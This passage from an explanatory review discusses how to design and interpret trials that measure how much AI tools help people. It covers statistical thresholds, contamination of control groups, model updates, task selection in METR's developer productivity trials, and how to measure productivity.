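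In that form, the result from Goh and colleagues would be much harder to misread than "AI doesn't help doctors". It would read roughly as follows. Among 50 physicians diagnosing six written cases in late 2023, access to GPT-4 changed the median score by an estimated 2 points (95% interval −4 to 8) compared with conventional resources alone. Claims about other physicians, cases or models would need further evidence.

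Under the most contentious guideline, researchers would need *p* < 0.005 instead of 0.05 before claiming a new effect of AI, because false findings in a young field can mislead both later studies and policy. Suppose one in ten tested ideas works and every study has 80% power. At the 0.05 threshold, 1,000 studies would produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive findings would be false. At 0.005, about 5% would be false.

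The stricter threshold requires about 70% more participants. With that threshold, a clinic that can recruit only 47 nurses per arm would have an even chance of missing a real rise from 75% to 85%. Under the framework, researchers can use a less strict threshold for direct replications and very large registered studies. They should also report exact *p*-values and describe evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong, so a result of 0.02 would still count as suggestive. Suggestive evidence may be enough for a clinic choosing between two similar displays, where a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to reverse.

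The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better. It asks for expert review and pilot tests before anyone uses the framework to design studies or inform policy. The guidelines also demand a lot of work from researchers, but the paper rejects a lighter version because the guidelines depend on one another. That argument is weaker for a small organisation, which would learn more from a study that met half of the guidelines than from no study.

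### Testing or describing?

Romero-Severson and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of statistical testing. In their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure. Five could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that has since been surpassed, and five could use only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT completed all three days at the first attempt, as did one of the other five. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear about half the time.

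The researchers concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. They argue that studies should instead describe in detail how people use the AI, and give observers' notes as much weight as scores. Their observations support part of this. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. People who used o1 said its long replies slowed them down. Developers could act on both problems, but would not have learned of either from completion rates alone.

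But variation between people is a reason to recruit more of them, since random assignment balances the groups only when they are large enough. Description can't replace the comparison either, because an observer who sees a nurse succeed with an AI can't tell whether she would have succeeded without it. Romero-Severson and colleagues also say that nobody currently uses such studies for a single yes-or-no decision, but a clinic has to make one when deciding whether to buy an AI, as does a company when deciding whether a model is safe to release.

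One proposed rule for choosing the sample size is hard to defend. It sets the number of people given the AI at 1 divided by the probability that a determined user would give up on the AI after a failed attempt, so a 1% chance of giving up calls for about 100 people. The aim is to observe successes that happen about 1% of the time, but with 100 people there is a 37% chance of seeing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people.

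The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. The May 2026 guidelines recommend interviews, screen recordings and chat logs to explain how an effect came about, and Romero-Severson and colleagues want large studies from which developers could build cheaper tests. A sensible order for the clinic is to watch a handful of nurses use the AI, fix what confuses them, and then run a trial large enough to test whether it helps. The clinic should not take the expected effect size from the pilot, because an estimate from ten people could be wrong by tens of points.

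### Reporting standards

Several standards set out what researchers should report, and they apply at different stages.

| Standard | Applies to | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale use with real patients | Intended users, safety and human factors |
| SPIRIT-AI | The protocol of a clinical trial, before it starts | The planned system, the workflow, and how people handle inputs and outputs |
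| CONSORT-AI | The report of a finished clinical trial | The skills users need, how people and AI interact, and an analysis of errors |
| STREAM | Developers' reports on new models | How a benchmark works, which model version took it, and how people compare |

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) places the first three in this sequence and advises researchers to document how clinicians review and override recommendations from the start, rather than after establishing the model's accuracy. The clinic's pilot would fall under DECIDE-AI. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, researchers using the DECIDE-AI checklist should describe the intended users and how the AI will fit into patients' care. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts took part in agreeing on the checklist, which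 also covers preparation for larger trials.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to CONSORT, the general standard for reporting randomized trials. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* describes how the developers started with 29 candidate items, surveyed 103 people in two rounds, settled the list at a two-day meeting and tested it with 34 participants. CONSORT-AI has therefore been scrutinized much more than the 33 guidelines. But according to the May 2026 framework, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI assume a medical setting and an AI that stays the same, which suits an X-ray classifier better than a chatbot.

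The STREAM standard covers benchmarks in chemistry and biology and, as the framework notes, excludes randomized trials of people using AI. However, an appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies. It recommends that researchers report how they recruited participants, what training and previous experience with AI those participants had, what they did to keep people to the rules of their group, and which effects the study was too small to detect.

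## What can spoil such a study, and how far do its results carry?

A clinic's trial can have the right arms, outcome and number of nurses and still give a misleading answer, because participants may break the rules and the AI may change before the trial ends. Published reports often leave out such problems. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people in July and August 2025 about 16 uplift studies, six on biology and the rest on subjects such as software, medicine and cybersecurity. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how those companies run their own studies.

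### Control groups that use AI anyway

People in the control group of a drug trial can't easily get the drug, as one interviewee pointed out, but anyone with internet access can open a chatbot. Suppose an AI raises nurses' accuracy from 75% to 85%, and 30% of the control group secretly use a chatbot that helps them just as much. The control group then scores 78%, the measured gain shrinks from 10 points to 7, and the clinic needs about twice as many nurses to detect it.

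Screen recordings can reveal this kind of cheating. The interviewees also suggested blocking websites, lending participants restricted laptops, and offering an "amnesty" after the study, when people can admit to using AI without penalty.

Another suggested remedy, removing the control nurses who secretly used a chatbot, can make the estimate worse. If those nurses were the weakest and would have averaged 65% without AI, the remaining control nurses average about 79%, and the measured gain falls from 7 points to 6. Keeping every nurse in her assigned group and adjusting for how many used AI is safer. If everyone in the AI group used it, the rate of use differed by 70 percentage points between the groups, and dividing the 7-point gain by 0.7 gives the true gain of 10. This adjustment assumes that the secret chatbot was as helpful as the clinic's AI.

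Even if nobody cheats, nurses may pass on what they learn from the AI to colleagues in the group without it. If the clinic can't randomize whole wards, it can reduce this sharing by scheduling the two groups at different times.

### Models that change during the study

A company can update a chatbot without renaming it. One interviewee's team planned an experiment around a model that could run code and install software. The team then noticed that the model was refusing many more requests, but could no longer get the earlier version.

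If the AI is updated during a study and everyone using it gets the new version at once, comparing people with and without the AI is still fair, but the result is an average over two systems. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, differences between their results may come from the people or from the versions. In a trial that lasts months, a change caused by an update could also be mistaken for users getting better or worse with practice.

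To check whether the AI has been updated, the clinic can send it the same few dozen test messages every day and watch for changes in its verdicts. The best remedy is a fixed version that the provider promises to keep available until the study ends. Failing that, the researchers can record the date of every decision and analyse the periods before and after the update separately.

### Skill and expectations

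The benefit of an AI depends on how well people can use it, so researchers should balance the groups on experience with AI and choose participants about as skilled as the eventual users. If experienced and inexperienced people benefit very differently, as Goh and colleagues saw among physicians, the average benefit probably will not hold for a different mix of users.

People also get better at using a model with practice, so what they can do with it now differs from what they will be able to do later. One interviewee complained that people often confuse the two. A clinic choosing software for next month may care mostly about current skill, but a company assessing whether a model could help someone do harm also needs to know what users will be able to do with it a few years after release.

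A study of people who have just started using a model can underestimate how much it would help them after practice. Suppose 4% of novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without the model and 5% complete it with the model. If a year of practice with the model would raise the 5% to 15%, the 1-point difference is falsely reassuring. Researchers can get a better estimate by training participants until their scores stop rising, or by testing the same people repeatedly and reporting the trend. But neither method can measure the effect of techniques that nobody has thought of yet.

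Drug trials can use a placebo, but people always know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Those who expect it to be brilliant may work harder or check its answers less, and those who don't get it may feel cheated and give up sooner. Graders can work without knowing who had the AI, but that doesn't change how participants behave. To measure the effect of expectations, researchers could give two groups the same AI but describe it as experimental to one and state of the art to the other. This effect gets in the way of measuring what a model can contribute, but a study of everyday use may need to keep it, because real users have expectations too.

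### Artificial tasks and moving baselines

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) tested GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, on a single task, writing a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues report that the AI made participants 56% faster. They object that most software work is nothing like this task, that participants could see the tests their code had to pass, and that the AI's training data probably included a lot of similar code.

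Unrealistic tasks can also hide a benefit. A study of misuse has to pick one route to a harmful goal, and an AI that doesn't help with that route may help with another. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion that, before the study starts, researchers ask experts and decision-makers what each possible result would imply about the real world. If the experts think no result would change their minds, the task is a poor substitute for the real one.

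Even in a realistic task, the measured benefit of a new model depends on the tools the control group has. Say people solve 40% of a set of problems with the software of 2022, 55% with today's ordinary software, which has some AI built in, and 60% with a new model. The new model adds 5 points over today's software, but AI as a whole has added up to 20 since 2022. A series of studies that each compare the latest model with current tools could find small gains every time and miss a large total. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing exactly what the control group could use and, where possible, keeping one comparison group on the same older tools in every study.

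### METR's first software trial

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run into several of these problems in its trials with software developers. In the first trial, between February and June 2025, Becker and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which other models have long since surpassed.

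Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts were even further off, with those in economics predicting a 39% reduction and those in machine learning 38%.

Defining the tasks before the coin flip was an important safeguard. Other studies in real workplaces had counted lines of code or proposed code changes, and AI can raise those counts by writing longer code or splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

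Becker and colleagues also checked whether the experiment itself had caused the slowdown. They found only 3 cases of cheating in 54 screen recordings. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who said the experiment had made them overuse AI slowed down about as much as the others. The slowdown more likely came from the size and age of the projects, how well the developers knew them, and the AI's unreliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

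Developers could always choose not to use AI, so anyone who knew when it would help should have been no slower with access to it. The slowdown suggests that they judged this poorly, which fits their mistaken belief that AI had saved them time. But the estimate of the slowdown is imprecise, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues also warn against applying it to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might have saved a lot of time even at the time of the study.

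### Who refuses to work without AI?

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. The 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
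|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero, so the table does not establish a swing from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup. METR (2026) thinks AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much, mainly because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest benefit were often missing.

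Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant said doing too much work the old way was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The lower pay probably also made people choosier.

For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40, so the average saving is 26%. If she submits all 100 to the trial, it will measure a saving of about 26%. A year later, a better AI saves 15% on the 60 tasks and 80% on the 40, for an average of 41%. But by then she is unwilling to do the 40 tasks without AI, so she submits only the other 60. The trial now measures a saving of about 15%, less than before, even though the AI has improved on every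 task.

In this example, 15% is still the right answer for the tasks she submitted, because she chose them before the coin flip. Selection after the coin flip is worse because it can bias the comparison even for the submitted tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks are the slow ones, working without AI looks faster than it is. Researchers can check for this by comparing how many tasks people complete in each condition.

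Task selection also occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says he held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large, open-ended ones. That trial may therefore also have made AI look worse than it was, though nobody knows by how much.

Reanalysis can suggest how large the bias might be but can't recover the missing data. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* raises the overall speedup estimate from about 6% to about 20% by adjusting for missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose assumptions that favour a high speedup, so the 20% is an illustration, not a best guess.

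Selection can also exaggerate a benefit. If the clinic asks for volunteers to try its AI, the nurses who sign up may be the ones who expect to gain the most from it.

### Trials in which everyone has an AI

METR has considered several new designs. One would assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants. Another option is to run shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade people to work without AI.

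A third option is to give everyone the same task and vary the model. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

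This design gives people less reason to refuse, and they can't choose an easier task. It also counts only the hours a person actively works. In the earlier trial, developers often did something unrelated while an AI agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. But everyone in the pilot had an AI, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. The result also comes from a single task, and the ratio could be quite different for another.

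An organisation can sometimes run a study without relying on volunteers. Companies often introduce a new tool in stages because they can't give it to everybody at once, and one person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a missed opportunity for research. If the clinic draws lots to decide which wards get its AI first, it can compare them with the wards still waiting, including nurses who would never have signed up for a trial.

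### How much faster, at what?

People choose different work once they have an AI, so its measured benefit depends on which tasks researchers count. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing code changes. Each document or change takes an hour. An AI halves the time for a code change. Her old workload of four documents and four changes would take six hours instead of eight, so she is 33% more productive at her old mix of tasks. If she keeps dividing her time equally, she produces four documents and eight changes. That work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so she is 50% more productive at her new mix.

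The value of her work rises by somewhere between 33% and 50%. The 33% figure leaves out what she gains by doing more of the work that AI speeds up. The 50% figure values each extra code change by the time it would have taken without AI, although she didn't think those changes were worth that much time before. The table also includes a case in which a code change takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. For the middle row, the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes.

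| Increase in | Code changes twice as fast | Code changes five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity at old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value of the work | 41% | 124% |
| Productivity at new tasks | 50% | 200% |

The ordering assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly, but the developers in METR's first trial did not.

The distinction may explain part of the gap between trials and what people say about themselves. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them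 and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be typical.

A gain for individuals may not become a gain for their employer. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity more than they raised software output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more code needed revision. If a team writes 10 code changes a week and its reviewers can handle 11, doubling the number it writes raises output by only 10%. A trial that gave the AI to one developer at a time would probably not show this bottleneck, because the reviewers would have little extra work.

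### Which findings should outlast the model?

Effect sizes are the findings least likely to last. The 19% slowdown applies to certain developers, projects and tools in early 2025, and the participant who wrote about the trial warned that citing it even three months later would be a mistake. The same is true of the 1.8-fold speedup with Fable 5. A result stated with its people, task, model and date remains true, but it becomes less useful for predicting what later studies would find.

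Findings that follow from the structure of a decision should last much longer. For example, a person with the final say must tell good advice from bad to improve on the AI, although this ability adds less to average accuracy as the AI's errors become rarer. Selection bias will also remain a problem, because holding back the tasks on which AI helps most will distort a trial of any model.

Findings about behaviour come somewhere in between. People will probably keep leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, as users did in the Oxford chatbot trial, but a chatbot that asks about them can reduce the harm. Developers may keep misjudging how much time AI saves them, but the error could shrink as they gain experience, or change direction. For findings like these, an effect's direction is a better guide to the future than its size.

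Researchers can repeat a trial with a newer model, but by then users usually have more experience too. Including the old model each time separates the two effects. Suppose a model adds 4 points compared with no AI in the first trial. Two years later, on the same tasks and with newly recruited people, the old model adds 7 points and a new one adds 12. The old model hasn't changed, so the extra 3 points come from the people, perhaps because they have become better at using AI, and the other 5 come from the better model. If researchers had tested only the new model, they would have attributed all 8 points to it. This method requires the old model to still be available, which is another reason for providers to keep fixed versions.

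The repeated trials should also record how often people follow the advice when it is right and when it is wrong. If *d′* stays the same while accuracy rises, people are benefiting from better advice or following it more readily, and they still need help spotting errors. If *d′* falls, the new model's mistakes may have become more convincing.

Repeated trials are expensive because each one needs new participants, whereas researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model. Paskov and colleagues report proposals for shared libraries of tasks, which would spread the cost of developing them and make results easier to compare. But if the tasks are fixed, researchers may settle on whatever is easy to measure, answers may leak into training data, and tasks that were hard in one year may be too easy to show any benefit two years later. Managers of the library could keep some tasks private and add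 harder ones before the old ones become useless. If participants do both old and new tasks in at least one round of trials, researchers can tell whether a drop in the measured benefit comes from the change of tasks or from the people and the AI.
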